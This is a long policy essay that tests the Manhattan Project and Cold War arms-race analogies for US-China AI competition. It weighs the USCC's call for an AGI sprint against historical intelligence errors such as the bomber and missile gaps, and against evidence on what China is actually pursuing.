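# Wartime Arms-Race Urgency as an Analogy for AI Competition

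## The argument from wartime urgency and the claims it rests on

American officials often compare the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with the Manhattan Project, the secret programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. They usually argue that a rival, nearly always China, might build the technology first, so the country needs wartime urgency. Such urgency is the readiness to spend, hurry and accept danger that comes from believing an enemy may get there first. Some safety researchers make the same comparison and conclude that this urgency is the main danger.

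The most explicit version comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In particular, the Commission asked that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give goods in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which obliges American suppliers to fill an order ahead of others.

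The Trump administration took up the comparison in 2025. That February, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons cites this and several similar remarks in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post on X by Wright's department: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". On November 24, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an executive order that calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

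Trump's order is narrower than that phrase suggests. It directs the Energy Department to build a computing platform on which scientists can train AI models on federal data and automate experiments, and to pick at least 20 problems for it in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The White House used the same historical name as the Commission, but the Commission wanted a project to build AGI, which is not among the order's goals. The order also brings no new money, since the work is "subject to available appropriations".

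The missile race and the space race come up almost as often. In the missile race of the 1950s and 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union built long-range rockets to carry nuclear warheads, and each tracked, and sometimes badly misjudged, how many the other had. The space race ran alongside it, from the first Soviet satellite in 1957 to the American moon landing in 1969, and the two countries competed largely for prestige. The Manhattan Project began in 1942 and tested a weapon in July 1945, and a month later the United States dropped two bombs on Japanese cities. Unlike the missile race, which had no set end point, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the American moon programme, were sprint projects, which take a large share of national resources for a few years to reach one goal.

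### Two kinds of race, and two sets of racers

An arms race is a contest in which two or more states build up weapons in response to each other. A technology race is a competition to be first to a new technology, whether or not it is a weapon. The second term fits AI better because AI is a general-purpose technology, which people use across the whole economy, like electricity. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) found that scholars tend to agree and keep "arms race" for the military applications of AI.

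It also matters whether the racers are states or developers, the companies and other organisations that build the most capable AI models. States compete for power and security, and no higher authority can enforce a truce between them. This leaves them open to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make a rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Developers compete for customers, investors and staff, and a government can, at least in principle, bind all the developers in its country with the same rule. So a person might think that the American and Chinese governments are hardly racing while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plainly are, or that the race between companies is easy to slow but the race between states is not.

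The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats the advertisement as part of a story that serves the companies telling it, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen making a similar point about China in an essay against AI safety regulation. A company's interest in a claim does not make the claim false, but it is a reason to check what China is doing separately from what an American company would like.

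Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the Commission's project, told Axios (2025) that it would have to rely on contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo had relied on contractors. Industrial firms did build and run the large wartime plants, but they were not competing with each other to finish the bomb. Contracts with several AI developers at once would fund rivals in a commercial race and might intensify it.

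### The five claims

Those who argue from wartime urgency rarely set out all their premises. Put in order, they come to something like this:

- Claim 1: The rival is racing. China is trying hard to reach the same goal and could get there first.
- Claim 2: Winning brings a large and lasting gain.
- Claim 3: Urgency speeds the work. People who believe an enemy is close behind, or ahead, get there sooner than they otherwise would.
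- Claim 4: The speed is worth the added risk.
- Claim 5: A government can create urgency and aim it, even without a war, at the goal it has chosen.

The second claim has weaker and stronger versions. In a fairly strong version, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the Commission's report, says that the country that gets ahead in the key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will shift the balance of power in its favor and profit "far into the 21st century". In the strongest version, the leader gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. People who expect that much usually have in mind superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. A lead that rivals can close in a year or two justifies accepting much less danger than a permanent one, so it matters which version a speaker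 is relying on.

Officials have been unusually frank about the fourth claim. The legal publication Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Vice President Vance has warned that if Americans paused for safety, they might end up under AI that Beijing controls. Both officials are comparing two risks, but in the remarks that Lawfare quotes, neither says how large either one is. The risks of moving fast include loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. When Axios asked Kuiken about that, he acknowledged that there were risks to confront and said he would rather see the American government hold AGI than the Chinese one. His answer leaves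 open whether anyone could keep control of it.

The conclusion needs all five claims, so the argument is more fragile than it sounds. If a reader considers each claim 80 per cent likely and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. The claims are not independent (a Chinese government that believed in a lasting gain would be more likely to race for it), so the figure only illustrates how someone can find each claim plausible and still doubt the argument as a whole.

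Separating the claims also shows where people disagree. A researcher who fears loss of control may agree that China is racing and that the prize is huge, and reject only the fourth claim. To that researcher, a larger prize implies a more powerful system and so a stronger case for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. An economist might accept the fourth claim and doubt the second.

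### From "this is like" to "act like this"

Speakers go from saying that AI competition is like the Manhattan Project to saying that we should act as we did in the Manhattan Project. This step needs its own argument, because the first claim is a description and the second is advice.

A commentary published by CAFE, a legal and political media company, in the week of the Genesis order addresses this gap by asking whether the United States is at war. The country had not declared war on China and was not fighting it. This matters to the comparison because war permits things that peace does not. Roosevelt could hide the bomb's cost from most of Congress, while other large scientific efforts, such as Apollo and the Human Genome Project, went through Congress in the ordinary way. A reader can therefore agree that AI is as momentous as the bomb without agreeing to wartime methods.

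Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project can also lead to advice other than racing, because the project offers more than one lesson. In The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025), the lesson is to invest in talent and steady research funding, which is nearly the opposite of a crash programme. In 2019, Martin and Halina, two scholars of the history and philosophy of science, found one strong likeness in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, which they took as a warning that a project can succeed at making a device and fail at managing it. In the Franck Report, a group of the project's own scientists in Chicago foresaw the arms race that followed and urged the government not to use the bomb in war, but the government used it.

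### How to test a historical analogy

*Thinking in Time* (1986) sets out a method for this that the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught at Harvard. The book, written for decision-makers with little time to spare, advises them to first sort what they have about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear, and what they are presuming. Only then should they write down a past case and list its similarities to the present and its differences. The order matters because people fill gaps in their knowledge with a vivid analogy without noticing. Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change the decision. Russell Alexander, a public health doctor, had asked this in 1976, when American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza and were preparing to vaccinate the whole country. The officials went ahead and more than 40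 million people took the vaccine, but the epidemic never came.

The Commission's recommendation is a good test case. Much of what the Commission knew in November 2024 was reassuring. It found that the United States led in AI models, total computing power and cloud services, and that the United States and like-minded countries together had the advantage in the advanced chips that AI needs. China was progressing fast, investing heavily and building AI for military use, but was having "mixed success" in the AI competition. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but that vote covered 32 recommendations on subjects ranging from online shopping to Taiwan, so it is weak evidence of what each of them thought about AGI.

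It was unclear whether China had a state project to build AGI at all. The AI findings in the Commission's summary deal with military uses, chips, computing, models and data, and they describe no such project. It was also unclear how far off AGI was, whether more money would bring it much closer, and whether its builders could control it. The definition of AGI was unclear too, because it combined two goals, and a country could reach one well before the other. The Commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which is the usual sense, but added that AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence.

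The argument depends mostly on its presumptions, and Kuiken was open about the largest. He told Axios that he had asked his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to report it. This rule has some merit because intelligence does come late, as it did when the first Soviet atomic test surprised Washington in 1949. If hurrying does little harm and coming second does a great deal, a prudent planner prepares for the worst. But hurrying does little harm only if the fourth claim is true, so the rule depends on a premise that it was supposed to support. It also leaves Alexander's question unanswered, since a lack of evidence that China is ahead would never count against it. The same rule favoured an American sprint for the bomb in 1942, the year Hitler decided against one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022).

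Now for the second list. The likenesses are real enough: both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, both have civilian and military uses, and several governments regard AI, as they once regarded the bomb, as critical to military power. For the differences, Martin and Halina supply five:

- Physicists had worked out the science of fission before the project began, whereas nobody has a settled theory of intelligence.
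- The bomb was a well-defined engineering problem, and after the first test everyone involved knew it had worked. There is no agreed test for AGI.
- The flight of scientists from Europe and the war itself put an unusual share of the world's experts on one task. AI researchers work for competing companies.
- The project had money on a scale that a state rarely gives to a single technical goal in peacetime.
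- Fear of a Nazi bomb drove the people doing the work.

Developers have made very rapid progress since 2019 without a theory of intelligence, so the first difference matters less than it did. Funding is no longer scarce either, although it has come from companies and their investors rather than governments. The point about the target holds up better. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, repeated it in CNAS (2025), arguing that AI is not a project with an endpoint and that the country that gains most from it may not be the one that builds the most advanced model first.

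Nearly all the similarities concern the stakes, so of the five claims they lend some support to the one that winning matters. The differences bear on whether urgency would speed the work and whether a government could create it in peacetime. Being at war was not enough for Germany, which had Werner Heisenberg and other first-rate physicists but got nowhere near a weapon because, as Martin and Halina see it, the other conditions were missing. The Commission proposed to copy the sprint because the stakes were similar, but there is much less similarity in the conditions that let the sprint succeed.

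*Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, may help explain why capable people keep using the analogy. It examines a comparable case, in which American leaders in 1965 used Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu to decide what to do in Vietnam. Khong argued that analogies help leaders make decisions, not just justify them afterwards. Leaders use them to define the situation, assess the stakes, find a remedy, predict whether it will succeed, judge whether it is right, and identify its dangers. On his account, the memory of Korea helps explain why Johnson's advisers chose gradual escalation over heavier force, since pushing too far in Korea had brought China into the war. Khong also drew on psychology to argue that leaders often choose badly because they pick a past case that looks similar on the surface and hold on to it when contrary evidence arrives.

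The Manhattan Project analogy performs the first five of Khong's six functions well. It defines the situation as a race against an enemy, sets the stakes at survival, prescribes a national programme, suggests that the programme will succeed because the original did so in three years, and justifies it morally by comparison with a just war. It performs the sixth function, warning of dangers, poorly. The story is usually told as if the only danger were coming second. It barely mentions danger from the technology being built, which is what worries opponents of a sprint to AGI.

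### Whether the nuclear comparison is worth keeping

Nuclear history may still be useful for thinking about AI, and the best evidence for this is Hatz's review. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and policy papers and found 43 works that draw on a nuclear case or theory to say something about governing AI. The writers pointed out how AI differs from nuclear weapons: it is software and hard to inspect, private companies lead it, it moves fast, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers.

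They still found the comparison useful in three ways that do not depend on close similarity. First, nuclear strategy has terms, such as deterrence and stability, that are precise enough to describe where AI differs. Second, nuclear history has examples of what fails. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed to lock in American dominance, and Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from the spying that nobody should put off AI safety work until just before the decisive step, because rivals would be too close behind to leave time for it. Third, statesmen seriously discussed bold proposals in the 1940s, which makes it easier to discuss bold ones now.

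That result has two limitations. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case, so the 43 works come from scholars who already thought the history was worth studying. The review also shows how scholars use the comparison, not whether their conclusions are right. Several of them acknowledge that this is hard to judge, because there was only one nuclear revolution and it cannot be repeated.

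Hatz's defence does not cover the Commission's call to "fund a Manhattan Project-like program". Hatz separates these three uses from the direct transfer of a policy, which does require close similarity, and the Commission's call is a direct transfer. A defender could reply that the Commission was only widening the range of options, the third of Hatz's uses. In that case, the Commission has given Congress a reason to study a sprint project, but Congress would need a separate reason to start one.

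Gibbons is more critical of the comparison, arguing in *War on the Rocks* in September 2026 that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks the comparison helps where it draws attention to how few people hold so much responsibility, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the heads of a few AI companies decide more or less alone which models to release. But it breaks down over how harm occurs. Unlike a warhead, which destroys what its owner aims it at, a released model does damage later and elsewhere, through whoever chooses to misuse it. Nuclear history contains nothing like the public release of a tool that anyone can use and improve. She concludes that the American government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is nearly the opposite of what the Manhattan Project's admirers ask for. Her argument also bears on the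 second claim, because a country that wins the race to a new model and then releases it spreads some of the danger to everyone.

In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that uncertain people comfort themselves with historical episodes that ended well for them, and that they talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. The essay expands on his *Financial Times* column, which *Al Bayan* published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026) ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"). In the column, he adds that the first atomic bombs could destroy a city but not a civilisation. Nuclear weapons reached the scale of danger that AI developers now discuss only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, so those who invoke 1942 are comparing AI to a less dangerous stage of nuclear development.

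Tooze's main objection concerns ownership and money. The state ran the Manhattan Project, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, and Wall Street now helps finance it, so the people in charge are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest. Tooze notes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of catastrophe and asked for pacing, others immediately suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their position. He also relays a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

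A supporter of the Commission could fairly reply that if private ownership is what separates AI from the Manhattan Project, a national project is a way to close the gap, and that Tooze has described the problem the Commission wants to solve. The novelty of AI doesn't settle much either, since Tooze himself ends up comparing AI to *Dr Strangelove* and *The Big Short*. The point about the stock market is harder to answer. Roosevelt could have stopped the bomb with an order, and few people outside the project would have noticed. A president who had helped finance an AI race, and then learned that China was not racing or that the systems were not safe, would have to stop it against resistance from suppliers and investors, including much of the stock market.

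## Checking whether the rival is racing

States have more than once raced against a rival that was not racing. The United States did this with the German atomic bomb, and again with Soviet bombers and missiles. The Soviet Union did something similar in the 1970s, when it expanded its biological weapons programme, perhaps partly because its leaders believed the Americans had secretly kept theirs.

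| Case | What the racing state believed | What was true | When it could have known | What it built meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Germany might have bombs in 1943 | Germany was doing small-scale reactor research | Probable by the end of 1943, certain by spring 1945 | The first atomic bombs |
| Bomber gap | 700 Soviet heavy bombers by mid-1959 | About 200 | In part from July 1956, mostly by 1958 | 500 B-52 bombers, planned for 1958 instead of 1959 |
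| Missile gap | 140–200 Soviet intercontinental launchers by mid-1961 | 4 | September 1961 | About 40 American intercontinental missiles by autumn 1961 |
| Biological weapons | The United States had a secret programme after 1969 | It had ended its programme | Announced in 1969, but hard for Moscow to verify | The largest biological weapons programme in history |

### The German bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German work. He assumed that the Germans were as clever as the Americans and had seen the same possibilities, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015). The Germans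 had seen them, but they thought a bomb would be harder to build than the Americans did. Just as the Americans were moving from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort they could not spare, and that nobody else was likely to manage it either.

The Allies learned only gradually that the German bomb programme was going nowhere. British intelligence had reached that conclusion by the end of 1943. It had a source inside a German scientific publisher, could follow Heisenberg's movements more easily than it would have expected if he were working on a bomb, and saw no sign of the industrial plants that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but would not treat the question as closed while reports of German uranium remained unexplained. Henry Stimson, the secretary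 of war, told a few congressmen that February that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies to seize German laboratories and papers, reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the following spring. He had reason to doubt, since failing to find a programme does not prove that there is none. But Wellerstein points out that the doubt was also convenient for Groves, because the thought of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it could justify almost anything.

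### The bomber gap and the missile gap

At an air display in 1955, the Soviet air force seems to have flown the same ten Bison bombers, probably all that existed, past the reviewing stand more than once in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history published with the declassified estimates, that implied a fleet of up to 40, allowing for aircraft under repair.

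In March 1956 the American intelligence agencies jointly forecast that by mid-1959 the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, a slower propeller-driven type. They had few facts about production, so they reasoned from what they thought Soviet leaders must want. They concluded that the Soviets would build a lot of bombers because they needed to be able to hit American nuclear forces and missiles were not ready. The analysts admitted they could not estimate the fleet's future size "with a confidence that satisfies us". General Nathan Twining told the president in *Report From the Chief of Staff of the United States Air Force* that on a visit to the Soviet Union his party had met "a blank wall" on bomber production.

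The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. Some retellings leave out the Bears, which makes the mistake look bigger than it was. Counting both, the forecast was about three and a half times too high. The first strong evidence against the forecast came in July 1956, when American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son and aide, compares the 1957 and 1958 estimates. In a year, the forecast of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1960 had fallen from 400–600 to 100–200. The Air Force had already acted in 1955, when, Time magazine reported, its secretary announced a 35 per cent acceleration in B-52 production after weeks of conflicting claims about Soviet air power.

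The missile gap followed almost at once. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and within weeks it launched the first satellite. In 1958 US intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962, or possibly 1961. Khrushchev encouraged this belief. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

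The doubts began in August 1959, when a panel of outside experts met and found that only 15 of the 20 to 30 additional Soviet test flights it had expected by July had taken place. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not a crash effort. CIA analysts then asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in large numbers, and worked out that a Soviet force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers. They found no trace of activity on that scale. By April 1960 an interagency group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range.

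The Air Force replied that the evidence existed and that the agencies were missing it. This claim was hard to refute, because spy planes had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. It also suited the Air Force, which wanted more missiles. In the August 1960 estimate, the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. Parkinson and Potter observe that the dissents in that estimate served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. Senator Stuart Symington also took a side, telling the president in *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower* that the CIA's director had heavily underrated Soviet progress.

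New evidence ended the argument in 1961. Satellites photographed the areas that spy planes had missed, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, told them that Khrushchev was bluffing. The Soviets had four launchers in mid-1961, while the February 1960 estimate had forecast 140–200.

Declassified estimates show that in June 1961 American intelligence agencies put the current number of Soviet long-range missiles at 50–100. In September they cut it to 10–25, in the document printed as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), though the Air Force still held out for about 50. Many accounts, including one in The American Prospect (1994), say that an American estimate that year found just four. Analysts settled on that figure later in the 1960s, but Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation,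 an Air Force research contractor, remembered learning it in September 1961, as The New York Review of Books recounts. He compared it with about 40 American missiles. That ten-to-one ratio is about right, but the agencies were not that sure of it at the time.

The Soviets were still racing, however. Their first intercontinental missile was huge and used a supercooled fuel that crews could not store in it for long. The agencies concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of these missiles while pressing ahead with a smaller successor. The Soviets already had an estimated 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. According to a later estimate in the State Department records, they had 205–235 intercontinental launchers by mid-1964. The Americans badly misjudged the size and timing of the Soviet build-up, but they were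 right that one was coming.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme on November 25, 1969. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* describes how the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities. Both superpowers then signed a treaty banning such weapons. At about the same time, the Soviet Union secretly began a much larger programme that used genetic engineering.

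Soviet leaders may have believed that Nixon was lying. American intelligence had given them reason to in the late 1960s, when it fed Moscow false information implying that the United States had a clandestine biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history, call this "a horrendous mistake". At the least, Soviet officials seem to have raised production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought that the Americans were doing the same, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), which draws on the same history.

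This is the weakest of the four cases, though, because fear of the Americans was only one possible cause of the Soviet programme, which dated from 1928. Zilinskas (2016) adds a domestic motive in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*: Soviet biology had fallen behind, and biologists appealed to the military as a way to bring genetic engineering into the country. The government documents are still secret, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish for certain why the programme existed or whom it was meant to attack. Still, the case shows that a country may not believe a rival's public promise to stop, even when the promise is true.

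### Races that were real

Intelligence agencies have also underestimated a rival's progress. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. A year earlier, the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date, and some American officials had expected the Soviets to need a decade or more. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project had saved their country years of work. If the American government had waited for clear proof of a Soviet bomb programme, it would have acted too late.

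Before the First World War, Britain was roughly right that Germany was racing to build a fleet of dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships that had made older ones obsolete. Britain could check this because German naval laws were public and battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch. Even so, in 1909 the British feared a secret German speed-up that turned out to be largely imaginary, and the government ordered eight ships that year instead of the four it had first planned.

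The mistakes seem to depend a good deal on how visible the work is. Observers could count battleships but not bombers in closed factories, and they found it very hard to tell a small uranium project from a large one until they had a source inside Germany or troops on the ground.

### Should a country make sure before it sprints?

The mistaken races suggest that nobody should call for an AI sprint, or join one, without being highly confident that a rival is sprinting too. If the rival is not, the sprint mainly makes a dangerous technology arrive sooner. Finding out what the rival is doing takes few resources compared with sprinting. In 1958, a few good satellite photographs would have been more useful to the United States than many missiles.

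One objection is that these cases were chosen because they were mistakes. They show that very able people can be wrong about a race, but not how often this happens. To know that, we would need to count all the cases, including the Soviet bomb, in which a state suspected a rival of racing, rightly or wrongly, or failed to suspect one that was.

The harder objection is that sprinting may have been the right decision given what people knew at the time. German scientists had discovered fission. Wellerstein argues that until 1942 the two countries were in similar positions and American fears were not unreasonable. If Roosevelt had waited in 1941 until he was highly confident of a German sprint, he would have risked the war on the assumption that a lack of evidence meant Germany wasn't sprinting.

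Suppose that a rival is racing with probability *p*, that letting it win would do harm *L*, and that sprinting would certainly prevent this but would do harm *C* whether or not the rival is racing. Sprinting is then a worthwhile bet if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*L*. Someone in 1941 who thought a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would be ten times as bad as the harm from an American project should have sprinted at any probability above 10 per cent, so "highly confident" would have been much too strict a standard for that person.

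For AI, the same formula can give the opposite answer. Someone who thinks a sprint carries a serious risk of losing control of the technology will put *C* close to *L*, and then even near-certainty that China is racing is barely enough to justify sprinting. If *C* is larger than *L*, sprinting isn't justified whatever China is doing. How much evidence we should demand therefore depends on how dangerous we think the sprint is, and people who disagree about that will keep disagreeing about China even after reading the same intelligence.

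I think a weaker version of the rule still holds, which is to keep checking after the sprint has started and to decide beforehand what would count as a reason to stop.

The American government had reason to start work on an atomic bomb in 1941 but much less reason to continue by the end of 1943. Groves had set a standard of proof for ruling out a German bomb that only Germany's defeat could meet, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project when the German threat faded. Michael Kuiken's rule of always expecting a Chinese surprise has the same flaw, because it applies regardless of the evidence about China.

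### What China seems to be racing for

"China is racing" could mean that its government is trying to build AGI as fast as possible, or that it wants AI in every factory, hospital and office as soon as possible. Either goal would produce ambitious plans, heavy spending and good models, but only the first resembles the Manhattan Project.

China's official plans mostly emphasise wide use of AI. In 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The numerical targets in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 are for adoption, with AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Xi Jinping likewise told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI work should be self-reliant and oriented towards applications.

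Chinese companies talk more like American ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI. In February 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said AGI was the company's primary aim, and Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. But these statements may be exaggerated, as Khrushchev's claims about Soviet missiles were, because chief executives want to impress investors.

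Spending gives a rough check. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in a year. The same share of China's GDP in 2024 would be about 540 billion yuan. The national AI investment fund that Beijing set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan in total, a ninth of that, to last for several years. Alibaba's promised spending comes to about 127 billion yuan a year. These figures leave out local governments, other companies and the armed forces, so they cannot rule out a wartime-scale effort, but the known central fund is far smaller than one.

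Computing capacity is harder to interpret. The USCC found in 2024 that the United States led in total computing power, and American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. If China has few giant training centres, its government may not want them, or it may be unable to get the chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the second possibility seriously in May 2025, saying that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor with unlimited computing power, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Anthropic supports the controls, so Clark was not a neutral observer.

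Analysts disagree about whether this evidence shows that China is racing. The USCC treats China as a competitor for AGI. The Cairo Review essay, whose author opposes the export controls, replies that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, have little or no connection with the military, and concentrate on civilian uses. It describes the race to AGI as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The companies' civilian status is weak evidence that they aren't racing, because OpenAI and Google are also civilian companies and are trying to build AGI.

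*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. This is an objection to the claim that winning brings a lasting gain, but it does not settle whether China is racing, because a government can race even if the gain would not last. The paper offers no evidence on what Beijing is planning or spending.

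OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models and train their own on them. This shows that Chinese companies follow the leaders closely and try hard to keep up. It is only weak evidence of the government's aim, since a country that wanted good, cheap models for its factories would do the same. If we think a model like R1 had a 90 per cent chance of appearing under a sprint to AGI and an 80 per cent chance under a push for wide use, its appearance should move even odds only to 9 to 8 in favour of a sprint.

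Better evidence would be something that we expect under one aim and not the other:

| What to watch | If Beijing is sprinting to AGI | If Beijing wants wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The state gathers them in a few very large training centres | They go to many companies and regions, largely to run existing models |
| Money | One or two laboratories get huge sums, whatever they earn | Subsidies go to the businesses and public services that use AI |
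| Researchers | Leading scientists stop publishing | They continue to publish |
| Models | Companies keep their best models secret | Companies release them for others to build on |
| Official targets | Dates for reaching new capabilities | Rates of adoption |

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He correctly guessed that the two countries were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. DeepSeek, by contrast, released its R1 model with a paper on how the company trained it.

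On this evidence, several Chinese companies want AGI, while their government mainly wants wide use and independence from American suppliers. China therefore seems less committed to a race than the rival in the Manhattan Project story. That could change, as the Soviet missile programme did once the second missile was ready. In September 1961 the American agencies thought that a rapid build-up would require a major construction programme, and that they would see it coming. A Chinese sprint would probably give similar warning if it depended on giant data centres, but it might give none if it depended on a better algorithm.

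A Chinese analyst who applied the table above to the United States could reasonably conclude that the Americans are the ones racing. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and the president has compared his science programme to the Manhattan Project. The Cairo Review essay describes leading American companies and their government moving towards closed development, in which the most advanced capabilities stay secret.

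### Companies race in the open

Public information is enough to tell whether AI developers are racing. They sell competing products, publish competing test scores and, as Arbel and Tokson note, change places on the leaderboards every month. When DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

A developer considering whether to slow down needs to know whether its rivals would slow down too. One discouraging precedent is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers invented and published in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. This is an imperfect test, because Google had not asked anyone to hold back or offered to do so itself, but it shows that a leader that fails to press its advantage can be overtaken.

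We can't tell from the companies' present behaviour which of them would gladly slow down if the others did, because those that would and those that would use the pause to get ahead are all racing today. We can't tell from their leaders' calls for pacing either, since a company loses nothing by asking for a pause it doesn't expect. We would learn more from a developer that named the conditions under which it would stop, let outsiders check whether its rivals had met them, and supported a law that bound it as well as its rivals.

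Such a law would settle the question for American developers, because none of them would have to trust the others. The usual objection is that Chinese companies would carry on anyway, which may be true. DeepSeek's speed in copying o1 suggests that American developers could lose their lead during even a fairly short pause.

A company four months behind could catch up during a four-month pause, but it would then have no leader to copy. So a developer that cites China as its reason for not slowing down needs evidence about what DeepSeek and Alibaba would do without an American model to follow, and nobody has yet been able to observe that.

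## Working out what the winner gains and how the rival responds

The United States won one such race and was the only country with an atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. Those four years are the best evidence we have of what a country gains from a lead in a new and frightening technology.

### The atomic monopoly

American leaders got less from their nuclear monopoly than they had hoped. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a foreign ministers' conference in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. They conceded almost nothing, and Byrnes afterwards called them "stubborn, obstinate" and said "they don't scare". Over the next three years, still without a bomb of its own, the Soviet Union installed communist governments across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

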